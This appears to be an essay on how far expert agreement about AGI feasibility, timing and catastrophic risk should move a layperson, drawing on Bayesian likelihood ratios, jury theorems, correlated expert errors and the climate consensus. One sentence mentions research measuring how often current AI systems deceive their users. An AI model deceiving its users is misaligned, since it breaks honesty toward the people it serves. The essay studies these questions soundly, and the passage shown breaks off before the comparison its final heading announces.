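# When expert agreement about AGI feasibility and risk should move a reasonable observer

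## What experts are asked about AGI, and how an opinion can be evidence

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is artificial intelligence that can do about the full range of human intellectual work. Whether anyone can build it, how soon, and how dangerous it would be are partly technical questions. Most people with a stake in the answers cannot check the technical arguments, so they rely on what experts say. Over the past decade, researchers have run large surveys of AI specialists, forecasting groups have collected probabilities of AI disasters, and scientists and company heads have signed public warnings. Journalists and politicians cite these, often as though they settled the questions.

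Expert agreement sometimes settles a question, at least for practical purposes. Most people could not defend the germ theory of disease against a determined skeptic, but they are still right to believe it. The difficulty is explaining what makes agreement good evidence in such a case, and how much of that applies to AGI.

### Feasibility, timing and catastrophe

Public debate conflates three questions: whether people can build AGI at all, when they will do it, and how likely it is to cause a catastrophe. Answering one doesn't commit anyone to a particular answer to the others. A researcher may be certain that machines can match human intelligence in principle and still expect this to take a century. Another may expect AGI within three years and see no great danger in it. The risk people have in mind is usually existential risk, which is the risk of human extinction or of a similarly permanent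 and severe loss of human power.

Experts can give the same probability and still disagree. Suppose two experts each put the chance of an AGI catastrophe this century at 8%. One thinks AGI is 80% likely to arrive and 10% likely to cause a catastrophe if it does, while the other puts those chances at 10% and 80%. A pollster would record agreement, though the two would probably want quite different government policies.

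Studies also define AGI differently. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a study by Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) at the research organization RAND, defines it as systems that can perform most economically valuable work at or above human level across many domains. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), a survey of 111 AI experts, defines it as systems better at scientific and technical research than the best human scientists. A machine could meet one definition without meeting the other. Sarma and colleagues attribute much of the apparent disagreement about AGI to such differences, but they judge that people with similar training who work in the same organizations and look at the same data still often reach very different conclusions about timing and risk.

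Each question calls for different knowledge. On feasibility, the people who design and train AI systems know most about what present methods can and cannot do, and cognitive scientists and neuroscientists know something about the human abilities a machine would have to match. Timing depends on chip supply, investment, electricity and regulation as well as engineering, so Sarma and colleagues would like econometricians and historians of technology to take part in the forecasting. No single profession covers everything that affects the chance of catastrophe. It depends partly on how the systems would behave, which machine-learning researchers can help predict, but also on who controls them, what armies and companies do with them, and whether institutions notice a mistake in time to correct it.

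So someone who builds AI systems is not necessarily an expert on how those systems will affect society. In *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise*, the psychologists Kahneman and Klein (2009) use "fractionated expertise" to describe the common case of a professional who has skill at some tasks in a field but none at others that look closely related. Auditors may be good with accounts receivable but much worse at spotting fraud. Financial analysts may judge a firm's commercial prospects well but have no skill at judging whether its stock is underpriced, since the price already reflects what everyone else knows. An AI engineer asked about human extinction is in something like the analyst's position, because the engineer knows the product but much of the answer depends on how everyone else will react to it.

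*Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* offers some direct evidence of the gap. In it, 78% of the experts agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, yet many did not know specific concepts from AI safety research, and the least concerned were the least familiar with them. The sample was modest, and the correlation may exist because people who already worry about AI read up on it. Still, the finding matters for who counts as an expert. In *Experts*, the philosopher Alvin Goldman (2001) distinguishes the primary questions of a field, which its researchers want to answer, from secondary questions about what the existing evidence and arguments are and how leading workers assess them. An expert in his full sense knows a great deal about both. A machine-learning researcher who has never met the main arguments about AI risk lacks the secondary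 knowledge, even if their own view of the risk turns out to be right.

### The likelihood ratio

An expert's opinion is evidence for a claim if the expert would be more likely to hold it were the claim true than were it false. The likelihood ratio measures how much more likely:

likelihood ratio = P(the expert says so, if the claim is true) ÷ P(the expert says so, if the claim is false)

To update a belief, a listener converts the prior probability into odds, multiplies the odds by the likelihood ratio, and converts the result back into a probability. Suppose a listener gives a claim a probability of 1%, or odds of 1 to 99, and an expert then endorses it. If experts of this sort endorse 80% of true claims like this one and 20% of false ones, the likelihood ratio is 4. The odds become 4 to 99, and the new probability is 4/103, or about 3.9%.

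Counting cases gives the same answer. Of 1,000 claims with a prior of 1%, 10 are true, and the expert endorses 8 of them. The other 990 are false, and the expert endorses 198 of them. So 8 of the 206 claims the expert endorses are true, or about 4%. The expert's testimony nearly quadruples the listener's probability, but the claim is still very unlikely to be true.

Another listener, who starts at 20%, has odds of 1 to 4. The same testimony raises those odds to 4 to 4, or 50%. Two people can hear the same expert, trust the expert equally, and reach very different conclusions without either making a mistake. Part of the public disagreement over AI risk probably arises this way, because one side finds the idea absurd to begin with.

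If experts would say the same thing whether or not a claim were true, the likelihood ratio is 1, and what they say is no reason for an observer to update. An executive who would announce that AGI is close whether or not it was, because investors like to hear it, gives no evidence that it is close. The same goes for a pessimist who has predicted ruin from every new technology. This is true even if both believe what they say.

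The method also applies to groups, where the evidence is the pattern of answers. For example, the median estimate in the AI Impacts survey was a 5% chance of extinction. A listener would have to ask how much more probable that result is if the danger is real than if it is not.

### Goldman's five kinds of evidence

Nobody can look up an expert's likelihood ratio, so a layperson has to estimate it from indirect evidence. Goldman asks how a layperson could do this when two supposed experts contradict each other and the layperson has no usable opinion on the subject. He finds five imperfect sources of evidence.

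Goldman's list begins with the experts' own arguments. A novice usually cannot judge the premises, many of which are what Goldman calls esoteric, meaning that only specialists can tell whether they are true. But a novice can notice when one expert answers every objection and the other does not, which is some evidence that the first knows more. Goldman is wary of relying on quickness and polish, because skilled debaters and well-coached witnesses have those too. Public debates about AGI give novices many such exchanges to judge, though their quality varies widely.

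Surveys and open letters supply agreement from additional experts. That agreement adds weight to a claim only if the additional experts are more likely to agree when the claim is true than when it is false, so the agreement of a disciple who believes whatever the guru believes adds no weight.

Observers can also consider how other experts have appraised an expert, as reflected in degrees, posts and prizes. A credential shows that established people in a field think someone has mastered its methods. For AGI, it is unclear which field's credentials are relevant. Newspapers routinely treat a distinguished career in machine learning as a credential for predicting humanity's future, though it only certifies skill at machine learning.

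Interests and biases are often the easiest thing for a novice to find out about. Goldman cites a 1999 study by Mark Friedberg and colleagues of published research on new cancer drugs. It found unfavorable conclusions in 38% of the studies funded by nonprofit organizations and 5% of those funded by drug companies. Suppose that both groups studied equally good drugs and that 38 drugs in 100 really were disappointing. Company-funded studies would then reach unfavorable conclusions about at most 5 of those 38, leaving at least 33 uncriticized, along with all or nearly all of the good drugs. The absence of criticism in a company-funded study would therefore have a likelihood ratio of at most about 1.15, which makes it almost worthless as evidence that a drug is good.

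People who work at AI companies have money and careers that depend on the technology, and people who work on AI risk have careers that depend on the risk. A novice can allow for both interests. Goldman worries more about a bias shared by a whole discipline, because the colleagues a novice might consult would have it too. For instance, a research community competing for funds may exaggerate the strength of its findings to outsiders.

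Goldman thinks the last of the five, past track records, may be the best. He argues that novices can use them because a claim that only specialists can assess at one time may be easy for anyone to check later. Only specialists can work out today whether there will be an eclipse over Santa Fe on a given day in 2130, but anyone there on that day will be able to see for themselves. An expert who repeatedly gets such predictions right has shown novices that the predictions rest on real knowledge. Novices then also have some reason to trust the people whom proven experts train and vouch for.

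When the predictions in such a record are probabilities, a standard way to score them is by calibration, the match between the stated probabilities and how often the events happen. Of all the things a well-calibrated person calls 10% likely, about one in ten occurs. A superforecaster is a generalist with an outstanding record in past forecasting tournaments. That record covers only questions that have already resolved, so it is weaker evidence of skill at questions about 2100. Forecasts of benchmark results or company revenue come due within a year or two, but few forecasts about AGI itself can be scored. Sarma and colleagues wrote in early 2026 that AGI forecasting lacks the resolved forecasts it would need for calibration.

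### Regular environments and feedback

When track records are missing, we can still ask whether the experts have been in a position to acquire the skill. Kahneman came to this question after spending much of his career showing how professional judgment fails, and Klein came to it after studying fire commanders whose snap decisions were very good. To their surprise, they agreed on two conditions for reliable intuition. The environment must be regular, so that cues people can observe are consistently related to what happens next. People must also have a proper chance to learn those cues, through long practice with quick and unambiguous feedback.

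Nurses in neonatal intensive care meet both conditions, and some of them can detect a dangerous infection before the blood test comes back positive. Stock pickers and people who make long-term political forecasts do not meet the first. Kahneman and Klein cite Philip Tetlock's long study of political and economic experts, who were no better at long-term political forecasts than untrained newspaper readers. They add that confidence is a poor guide to skill, because people who lack skill in a task have no internal sense that they lack it.

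The question of whether AGI can be built partly meets these conditions. AI researchers get fast, clear feedback on whether a technique works because they train and test models many times a year. Sarma and colleagues also note that scaling laws, the measured relationships between a model's performance and its size, data and computing power, have shown empirical regularity. This feedback and regularity should give researchers good intuitions about the next step. But no one has had earlier cases to practice on when judging whether a whole approach will reach human-level ability across the board.

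Expert forecasts of timing become less reliable the further away the date is. Forecasters predicting next year's models can draw on regular trends and soon learn whether they were right. A forecast for 2050 depends on wars, recessions and elections, so it resembles the long-range political forecasting that Kahneman and Klein regard as nearly hopeless. Forecasts can also influence the outcome, since a confident prediction that AGI is near may attract funding that speeds its arrival.

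Both conditions are almost entirely unmet for forecasts of catastrophe. Researchers have no earlier AGI from which to learn the warning signs, and forecasters who wrongly give extinction a low probability won't survive to learn from the error. Researchers do get feedback on parts of the problem, such as how often current systems deceive their users, and their judgments about those parts deserve more trust than their overall estimates of the probability of catastrophe.

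Kahneman and Klein wrote about intuition, but some expert predictions rest on calculation rather than practice, as when astronomers predict an eclipse. An expert who can lay out a tested model, with inputs that others can check, may deserve belief even where a hunch would not. So it matters whether a stated probability of disaster came from a worked argument or from a gut feeling the expert had while filling in a questionnaire.

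### Deferring and weighing

A layperson who has found a credible expert must still decide what to do with her own earlier reasons. *Epistemic Authority and Its Critics* (Zagzebski 2014) defends the preemption view against several objections. On this view, the fact that the expert believes something should replace the layperson's own reasons rather than be weighed alongside them. This holds only if she has conscientiously judged that she is more likely to reach the truth by believing what the expert believes than by working it out herself.

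The best case for deferring to experts, rather than weighing their opinions against one's own, is an argument about track records that goes back to the legal philosopher Joseph Raz. If a layperson is right about 60% of some class of yes-or-no questions and an expert is right about 90%, with independent errors, they will disagree on 42 questions out of 100, and the expert will be right on 36 of those. If the layperson backs her own judgment in a third of the disagreements, with only her own opinion to guide which ones, she ends up right 80% of the time. If she always defers, she is right 90% of the time. Weighing therefore makes her less accurate, even though it feels more responsible. It also relies on the judgment she has just admitted is weaker. And if the expert already knows everything she knows, the expert's verdict already takes her reasons into account, so weighing them again counts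 them twice.

Another philosopher, Arnon Keren, objected that an investor must either sell a share or keep it, whereas someone deciding what to believe can also suspend judgment. Zagzebski answered that the authority can suspend judgment too, and can advise that the matter is open. Experts often give that advice about AGI.

Jennifer Lackey (2018), in *Experts and Peer Disagreement*, argues that an expert's word is always evidence to weigh with everything else one knows, as a juror weighs the testimony of expert witnesses on both sides. Her strongest point is that preemption excludes the reasons I need to recognize an outrageous claim. If a pastor whom I regard as a moral authority tells me that women are morally inferior to men, I can recognize the claim as outrageous only by comparing it with other things I know. She also denies that Raz's argument establishes preemption. Someone who gives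 the expert's word so much weight that it always wins will do exactly as well as someone who defers, and someone who follows the expert except when she knows the expert is wrong will do better.

Lackey argues that even a complete novice may have something to weigh, because she may have plenty of evidence about the expert even if she has none about the subject. She may then defer almost entirely and still be weighing evidence.

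*Preemptive Authority* defends preemption against the objection that experts sometimes make outrageous judgments. It argues that some of these judgments are true, so outrageousness alone is no reason to reject one, and that a layperson who accepts preemption still has ways to reject others. Claims about AGI such as "machines may kill everyone" and "machines will soon do all the work" strike many people as outrageous on first hearing. A listener who dismisses them for that reason alone is trusting a reaction formed without any experience of such machines.

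For most of what people want to know about AGI, though, Lackey's approach seems more workable. Preemption needs an authority, and on timing and catastrophe the candidates contradict one another. Lackey objects that reasons which replace all others cannot be weighed against each other, so a layperson with two opposed authorities has no way to decide between them. Zagzebski's own condition is also hard to meet on catastrophe, where experts have little regularity or feedback to learn from. *Expert authority and its assessment* (2025) adds that a person's authority on a particular question, unlike her general expertise, depends on how well founded her belief about that question is. An engineer may have authority on whether a training method works but not on whether humanity survives the result. A layperson can simply adopt the engineer's opinion about the method, but needs a likelihood ratio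 for her opinion about survival. The same is true of the combined opinion of a thousand engineers, whose ratio depends on how much they think alike.

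## How much agreement adds when experts share training and sources

In 1785 the French mathematician Condorcet proved a theorem that is still the classic argument for trusting large groups. It concerns a group voting on a question with two possible answers, one of which is correct. Condorcet assumed that every voter has the same chance of being right, above one half, and that the votes are independent, so one voter's mistake makes another's neither more nor less likely. Under these assumptions, a larger group (with an odd number of members, to avoid ties) is more likely to reach the right majority verdict, and its chance approaches 100% as the group grows. If each voter is right 60% of the time, the majority is right about 65% of the time in a group of three, 75% in a group of 11 and 98% in a group of 101.

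If each of 101 voters were right only 40% of the time, the majority would be right about 2% of the time. Nobody knows whether AI researchers are right more or less than half the time about human extinction. Even very competent experts can violate the other assumption, that their judgments are independent.

Suppose ten witnesses support a claim, and each statement has a likelihood ratio of 2. If the witnesses reached their views independently, the ratios multiply to 2¹⁰, or 1,024, and a listener who began with 1% confidence in the claim should end at about 91%. If nine of them copied the tenth, the same ten statements have a combined ratio of only 2, and the listener should end at about 2%.

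### Common causes of error

People who have never met can still make the same mistakes. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) notes that even voters who vote in secret typically share evidence, such as witness reports, as well as a language, concepts, a method, and sometimes a hot or noisy room. If one juror reaches the right verdict, that suggests the evidence was not misleading, so the others are more likely to be right too. One juror's mistake likewise makes mistakes by the others more likely.

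Adding jurors does not correct misleading evidence. Suppose the evidence at trials points toward the truth in 80% of cases and away from it in 20%, and each juror independently follows the evidence 70% of the time. A single juror is then right 62% of the time. A larger jury follows the evidence more reliably, which helps in most cases but makes a wrong verdict more likely when the evidence is misleading. As the jury grows, its accuracy climbs toward 80% but never passes it, because the shared evidence points toward the truth in only 80% of cases.

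### The effective number of experts

Surveys about AGI mostly ask for dates and probabilities, so the relevant mathematics is that of averaging estimates. *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources* (Clemen and Winkler, 1985) showed that dependent sources are worth as much as a smaller number of independent ones. When the experts are equally reliable, simple algebra gives that number.

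Let each expert's estimate be the truth plus an error. The errors average out to zero in the long run, each has a variance of σ² (variance is a standard measure of spread), and the errors of any two experts have a correlation of ρ. The average of n such estimates then has this variance:

variance of the average = [nσ² + n(n − 1)ρσ²] ÷ n² = σ² × [1 + (n − 1)ρ] ÷ n

The term nσ² comes from the experts' individual errors, and the term with ρ comes from the pairs of experts who err together. The average of m fully independent experts would have a variance of σ² ÷ m. Setting the two variances equal and solving for m gives:

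effective number of experts = n ÷ [1 + (n − 1)ρ]

The last column of this table uses the number of people who answered the AI Impacts survey.

| Error correlation ρ | 10 experts | 100 experts | 2,778 experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 100 | 2,778 |
| 0.01 | 9.2 | 50 | 97 |
| 0.1 | 5.3 | 9.2 | 10 |
| 0.3 | 2.7 | 3.3 | 3.3 |

However many experts a survey includes, their answers cannot carry more information than those of 1/ρ independent experts, where ρ is the correlation between the respondents' errors. If ρ is 0.1, that limit is 10. The first ten respondents are then equivalent to more than half as many independent experts as all 2,778, and doubling the survey would add the equivalent of less than 0.02 of an independent expert.

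The formula also shows how far agreement should move a belief, at least when errors are normally distributed, the case Clemen and Winkler examined most closely. If all the experts give the same estimate, the group's likelihood ratio is one expert's ratio raised to the power of the effective number. If 2,778 experts agree and each has a ratio of 2, their joint ratio at ρ = 0.1 is about 1,000, enough to raise a listener's belief from 1% to 91%. At ρ = 0.3 it is about 10, which raises the belief only to 9%. With this many experts, the result is much more sensitive to ρ than to the size of the survey.

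We can't infer ρ from how much experts agree, because ρ is the correlation between their errors, not their opinions. Competent people often agree because they are often right. Barnett points out in *Belief Dependence* that two students who each answer five out of six questions correctly must give the same answer at least two-thirds of the time, even if neither has looked at the other's paper. He counts two people's beliefs as fully independent if, once we know whether the claim is true, learning one person's belief tells us nothing more about the other's. Astronomers who all predict the same eclipse pass that test if the truth accounts for all their agreement.

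Measuring ρ, the correlation between experts' errors, requires knowing the right answers, and nobody has measured it for AGI. It can't be inferred from the spread of answers in a survey, because if every forecast were ten years too early, the spread would be the same as if the forecasts were right on average. A large sample gives a narrow margin of error around what researchers think, but that margin doesn't cover any error they all share. Someone could estimate ρ for short-range forecasts by collecting several years of them and checking whether the forecasters missed in the same direction, but nobody knows whether that estimate would apply to forecasts about extinction.

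### Whether followers add evidence

Philosophers have argued about the extreme case, in which one expert simply follows another. Goldman's analysis splits the joint likelihood ratio of two agreeing experts, X and Y, into a product:

joint ratio = (ratio for X alone) × P(Y agrees with X, if the claim is true) ÷ P(Y agrees with X, if the claim is false)

For a guru's disciple, both probabilities in the last part are 1, so only the ratio for X alone remains. If Y adopts X's opinions only 40% of the time, but is no more likely to do so when X is right than when X is wrong, the ratio of the two probabilities is still 1 and the result is the same. Goldman calls such a person a non-discriminating reflector. To add evidence, Y must have some chance of catching X's mistakes, either by investigating separately or by listening to X's reasons and looking for flaws in them.

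*When experts disagree* (Coady, 2007) rejects the principle that a wholly dependent opinion adds nothing, and offers a qualified defense of going by the numbers. According to Alves and Posselt's *Desacordo e deferência a especialistas*, Coady's main idea is that followers may be good judges of whom to follow. People who repeat a meteorologist's forecast may know nothing about weather but a good deal about which meteorologists have been right before. If several sensible people trust the same forecaster, a newcomer has more reason to trust that forecaster too.

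Coady is right about the newcomer, but Goldman's formula can accommodate the case. A listener who is unsure whether X is reliable should think that careful followers are more likely to have chosen X if X is reliable, and that a reliable X is more likely to be right. For this listener, then, the followers are more likely to agree with X when X's claim is true, so the ratio for their agreement is above 1. But followers who vet only the forecaster, not the forecast, can at most convince the listener that the forecaster is reliable. If reliable forecasters are right 90% of the time on such questions, even a million followers cannot raise the listener's confidence in the forecast above 90%.

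Lackey (2013), as Barnett presents her argument, distinguishes people who parrot a source from people who rely on it autonomously. Autonomous believers assess the source's reliability, watch for contrary evidence and compare the claim with what they already believe. Lackey holds that their agreement can add some evidence even though their belief rests entirely on the source. She agrees that people who parrot a source add none, but she attributes this to their irrationality and sees no need for a general rule about dependence.

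Barnett's exam example shows how much agreement can add when someone checks a copied answer. Beth is right on five in six yes-or-no questions, so the odds that her answer is correct are 5 to 1. Chad copies her answer and then checks it, with a 50% chance of catching a mistake. If he never changes a right answer, he is twice as likely to agree with Beth when she is right as when she is wrong. His agreement therefore raises the odds to 10 to 1, and the probability that she is right from 83% to 91%. If he checks but never changes any answer, his agreement adds no evidence.

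Barnett still thinks Lackey is wrong to do without a rule about dependence, and he has a good counterexample. Dawn tells the sex of chickens by their head movements, while millions of other people tell it by their strut. Each method is right 90% of the time, and nobody ever misapplies either. Dawn judges a passing chicken to be female, and the millions judge it to be male. An onlooker who knows all this should think the two answers equally likely, because each is supported by one equally reliable method. The millions need not have copied anyone, and none of them is irrational. Their opinions count as one because an observer who knew their method could have predicted all the others from any one of them.

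This seems to me the most useful test for surveys of AGI experts, since few AI researchers are disciples of anyone but a great many use the same methods. Barnett adds a related case, in which someone asks three friends a question and adopts the most popular answer. That person may be more accurate than any of the friends, but adds nothing for a listener who has already heard from all three. A researcher who answers a survey with the median from the previous one is in the same position.

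### What dissent reveals

If experts who follow others add little evidence, a few dissenters may be reassuring. Dellsén argues in *Consensus versus Unanimity* that a large majority with some dissenters is often better evidence for a theory than complete agreement, because complete agreement raises the suspicion that people have stopped judging for themselves. He gives the example of N-rays, a nonexistent form of radiation that the eminent physicist René Blondlot claimed to have discovered in the early 20th century. Several other French physicists then reported seeing N-rays, and many of their colleagues came to believe in them.

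Dellsén describes a toy case in which a layperson knows that at least 51 of 100 experts accept a theory. The layperson thinks there is a 1% chance of groupthink, in which case virtually all the other experts simply adopted the majority view. Without groupthink, each of the other 49 would have a 90% chance of accepting the theory if it is true and a 10% chance if it is false. On these assumptions, agreement by 95 of the 100 experts supports the theory most strongly. Agreement by all 100 supports it only about as much as agreement by 86.

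Honest, fallible experts would almost never be unanimous. If each of 49 experts independently had a 90% chance of accepting a true theory, the chance that all of them would accept it is 0.9⁴⁹, or about 0.6%, whereas groupthink makes unanimity quite likely. Unanimity should therefore lead a layperson who thought groupthink was unlikely to suspect it seriously. This result depends on the layperson's initial probabilities, and Dellsén excludes matters on which experts could hardly be mistaken, such as whether the Earth is round.

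People can also dissent without thinking independently. In another of Barnett's cases, Chad rolls a die and copies Beth's answer unless he gets a six, in which case he writes the opposite. He disagrees with her one time in six, but his answers add no information to hers. People may likewise dissent to get attention or to please their employer, and a few such dissenters would make a field look more independent than it is.

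The argument has limited reach for AGI because experts come nowhere near 95% agreement on when it will arrive or how likely a catastrophe is. An earlier argument of Dellsén's applies more widely. Dellsén argues in *When Expert Disagreement Supports the Consensus* that disagreement among a field's experts on one issue is a reason to trust them on the theories they do agree about. AI researchers disagree publicly about timelines, risk and whether present methods are a dead end, so they are probably not just deferring to one another. An outsider can therefore put more trust in whatever they do agree on.

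### Shared evidence and shared bias in machine learning

Machine-learning researchers' views have many causes in common. Many researchers learned the subject from the same few textbooks and try to publish at the same few conferences. They judge progress by the same benchmarks, which are standard sets of test problems for AI systems. A few companies employ most of the people who train the largest models, and colleagues at one company see the same unreleased results and own the same stock. Much of what researchers have read about extinction from AI goes back to a few writers, such as Nick Bostrom and Eliezer Yudkowsky. Some people enter the field, especially work on risk, because of beliefs they already hold.

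Some of this overlap does not make the experts less accurate. Suppose ten researchers each run one experiment to measure the same quantity. If they report separately, an observer can average the ten reports and cancel much of the error. If they pool their results first, all ten will report the same number, their errors will have a correlation of 1, and the effective number of experts will be one. But that number is as accurate as the average of ten separate reports, so sharing evidence has made each researcher more accurate. The observer goes wrong only by counting the ten identical reports as ten separate confirmations instead of one.

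Now suppose all ten researchers used an instrument that reads two degrees too high. Their average will be two degrees too high, and so would the average of ten thousand researchers using the same instrument. Counting the ten as one researcher doesn't help, because that one reading is still too high. An observer who knows which way the instrument errs should correct for it, and one who knows only that such instruments are often faulty should be less certain of the result.

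Forecasts about AGI probably contain both kinds of overlap. Scaling laws, for example, are shared evidence. If 500 researchers expect further progress because of the same published curve, an observer has one curve and 500 opinions about how to read it. Those opinions are worth something where the researchers have looked for flaws in the curve.

Benchmarks may bias forecasts, because their designers favor tasks that a computer can grade, and AI systems may improve faster on those than on work whose quality is hard to measure. Researchers who judge progress by benchmark scores would then all tend to expect AGI too early. The opposite bias is just as easy to imagine, since people who spend their days fixing a model's failures may all underrate it. On risk, researchers who have read the same few books could share the mistakes in them, and those who have read none would all be unfamiliar with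 the arguments.

Asking people from other fields could add much more than asking more AI researchers. Suppose AI researchers' errors have a correlation of 0.3 with one another, and a pollster has already asked 2,778 of them. By the formula, asking another 2,778 would raise the effective number by about 0.001. Asking ten equally accurate economists would raise it by 2.7 if their errors also had a correlation of 0.3 with one another but none with the AI researchers' errors. In practice, the economists would learn what AI can do mostly from AI researchers, so they would share some of the same errors, and they may be less accurate on technical matters. Asking them would still be a better use of the pollster's time than asking another few thousand AI researchers.

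Asking experts for their reasons also helps, because an observer can't tell from a probability alone whether it came from a private experiment, a famous essay or a colleague's opinion. An observer who knows the reasons can count each piece of evidence once and look for assumptions that all the experts share.

### The illusion of consensus

Laypeople seem to be bad at this kind of discounting. In *The Illusion of Consensus*, Yousif, Aboody and Keil (2019) asked 240 Americans, recruited online, to read invented news articles about the Japanese economy. One group of 80 read four optimistic articles, each citing a different expert, and one pessimistic article. Another group read the same articles, but with all four optimistic ones citing the same expert. A comparison group read only one article on each side. Everyone then rated, from 0 to 100, how far they agreed that the economy would continue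 to improve.

Citing four separate experts raised agreement by 15 points over the comparison group, and citing one expert four times raised it by 13. The difference between the two was not statistically significant. Participants had noticed the repetition. They were good at picking out the names of the experts they had read about, and the result held among those who identified every source correctly.

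Readers might reasonably believe a source that four journalists cite, since journalists may check their sources. So Yousif and colleagues repeated the experiment with essays about a Swedish tax proposal by students who plainly lacked the expertise to verify anything. Separate sources added 12 points and a repeated source added 11. When participants in another version had to identify the sources before giving their rating, the figures were 14 and 11. After the researchers dropped the highest and lowest fifth of ratings in each group, the repeated source carried less weight than the separate ones, though still more than a single article. A replication of this version produced the same pattern.

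In a fourth experiment, people first said which kind of agreement they found more believable. Half chose separate sources, 16% chose the repeated source and 33% thought them equal. Even among those who chose separate sources, a repeated source raised agreement by 14 points, compared with 20 for separate ones, and the gap was again not significant. But each group had only about 40 such people, so the test could easily have missed a real difference of six points.

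These results leave open the possibility that people pay some attention to sources. Yousif and colleagues concede that readers might assume even the students had chosen the most persuasive source, an idea close to Coady's defense of followers. That could justify giving a repeated source some extra weight, but hardly as much as four separate sources.

In the last experiment, the articles were about whether a bear had appeared on a high school campus, and the sources were students who said they had or had not seen it. This time people did discount repetition. Four separate witnesses raised agreement by 23 points, while one witness cited four times raised it by only 4. Yousif and colleagues suggest that the illusion is strongest for claims that nobody can check by looking. AGI forecasts are much more like forecasts about the Japanese economy than like reports of a bear.

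## The climate consensus and the International AI Safety Report compared

Climate scientists' agreement that people are warming the planet is the standard example of a consensus that laypeople should accept without checking the science. The agreement is unusually broad, but that is only part of the reason to trust it.

### Counting climate papers

The best-known figure for the climate consensus, 97%, comes from *Quantifying the consensus on anthropogenic global warming in the scientific literature* (Cook, Nuccitelli and colleagues, 2013). They collected 11,944 abstracts of papers from 1991 to 2011 that matched the phrases "global warming" or "global climate change", and rated each abstract's position on whether humans are causing the warming. Of these abstracts, 32.6% endorsed the idea, 0.7% rejected it, 0.3% expressed uncertainty and 66.4% took no position. Among the roughly 4,000 that took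 a position, 97.1% endorsed the idea.

People who repeat the figure often leave out that qualification, which makes it sound as though 97% of all the papers endorsed the consensus. The omission is misleading, but it doesn't weaken the conclusion much. Few abstracts restate what their readers already accept. When Cook and colleagues invited authors to rate their own papers, a smaller share were rated neutral, so some of the abstracts that took no position probably belonged to papers that did. Of the self-rated papers with a position, 97.2% endorsed the consensus.

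The main published criticism concerns the ratings. *Comment on 'Quantifying the consensus on anthropogenic global warming'* (2016) objects that the study omitted tests for systematic differences between raters, left many abstracts unaccounted for and did not explain how it kept the raters independent of one another. Cook's team could point to the authors' own ratings. These did not depend on the raters, though they came only from authors who chose to reply. The team also pointed to earlier work using other methods. A 2009 survey of Earth scientists found 97% agreement among those who actively published climate research, and an analysis of climate researchers' public statements also found 97%.

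Lynas and colleagues updated the count in *Greater than 99% consensus on human caused climate change* (2021). They drew a random sample of 3,000 from 88,125 climate-related papers published since 2012 and found four that were skeptical of human-caused warming. They also searched the whole set for keywords that skeptics tend to use and found 28 skeptical papers. They concluded that the consensus exceeds 99%.

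The 97% and 99% figures are not directly comparable, because Lynas and colleagues measured the consensus as a share of all papers, including those that took no position. By that measure, the 2013 study would also have found about 99%, since only 0.7% of its abstracts rejected human-caused warming. The share of skeptical papers does seem to have fallen, from 0.7% to about 0.1%, though the two teams searched for papers differently.

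Neither study counted independent judgments. Many of the papers come from the same research groups and use the same temperature records and models, so their errors may be correlated. A layperson therefore needs to know something about how the scientists came to agree.

### The evidence behind the agreement

Scientists have been testing ideas about what controls the climate since the 19th century. In the mid-1800s, the physicist John Tyndall measured how carbon dioxide absorbs heat radiation in the laboratory, and in 1896 the chemist Svante Arrhenius calculated how much a change in the amount of the gas in the air would warm or cool the Earth. Thermometers, satellites and shrinking glaciers have since shown that the planet is warming, and isotopes in atmospheric carbon dioxide show that much of the added carbon comes from fossil fuels.

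Researchers can also tell one possible cause of warming from another. A brighter sun would warm both the lower atmosphere and the stratosphere above it, but extra carbon dioxide should warm the lower atmosphere and cool the stratosphere. Syukuro Manabe and Richard Wetherald's climate model predicted that second pattern in 1967. The prediction could easily have failed if the theory had been wrong, but instruments later recorded the pattern.

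People with different interests have reached the same conclusion. Scientists at the oil company Exxon projected substantial warming in the late 1970s and early 1980s. Richard Muller, a physicist who doubted the quality of the temperature records, led a new analysis partly funded by a Koch family foundation. In 2012 he announced that humans had caused almost all of the warming.

### Miller's three conditions

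Researchers sometimes agree because they share a bias or an opponent. In *When is consensus knowledge based?*, the philosopher Boaz Miller (2013) therefore argues that a layperson may infer that a claim is true from expert agreement only when shared knowledge best explains that agreement.

Experts may also agree by luck, because the evidence misleads them all, or because they decide to agree for reasons unrelated to the truth. Miller's example of the last is a 1956 report on atomic radiation from the US National Academy of Sciences. The geneticists who drafted it disagreed deeply about safe doses but presented a united front. They feared that physicists would otherwise claim expertise on radiation safety, and they thought the public could not cope with scientific uncertainty.

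Miller proposes three conditions for ruling out such explanations. A consensus can meet each of them to a greater or lesser degree.

**Social calibration** means that the experts share standards of evidence, a formalism such as a set of equations, and a basic picture of what they are studying. Without it, they may agree only on wording. At a 1994 United Nations conference in Cairo, delegates endorsed a document on population whose key terms, such as "reproductive rights", different countries could interpret differently. Opinion polls have a similar weakness, since pollsters don't check that everyone understood the question the same way. Experts can still disagree about some things, as physicists do when they interpret quantum mechanics in conflicting ways while using the same mathematics. Miller would limit their consensus to the observable results that the mathematics predicts.

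Climate scientists meet this condition well. They measure warming in degrees and trapped heat in watts per square meter, and they rely on the same physics. Their consensus is also limited in scope. Scientists who agree that humans are causing the warming still disagree about exactly how much warming a doubling of carbon dioxide would add.

**Apparent consilience of evidence** means that varied lines of evidence all seem to support the claim, and that the experts are not ignoring or suppressing evidence against it. Miller prefers this condition to Goldman's test of whether experts formed their views independently. Experts who divide up the work and criticize each other's results no longer have independent opinions, but they can reach better-supported views than any of them would have reached alone.

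Miller also thinks that a varied group of experts does not guarantee varied evidence. For about 30 years, medical researchers wrongly agreed that excess stomach acid caused peptic ulcers, and he attributes the mistake to several unrelated factors that all happened to favor the acid theory. A prominent scientist had published an apparent refutation of the rival theory that bacteria caused ulcers. Accepted physiology held that the stomach was too acidic for bacteria, and drug companies made more money from selling antacids indefinitely than from a single course of antibiotics. Climate research is much less vulnerable to this kind of accident because laboratory physics, atmospheric chemistry and temperature records could each have contradicted the others.

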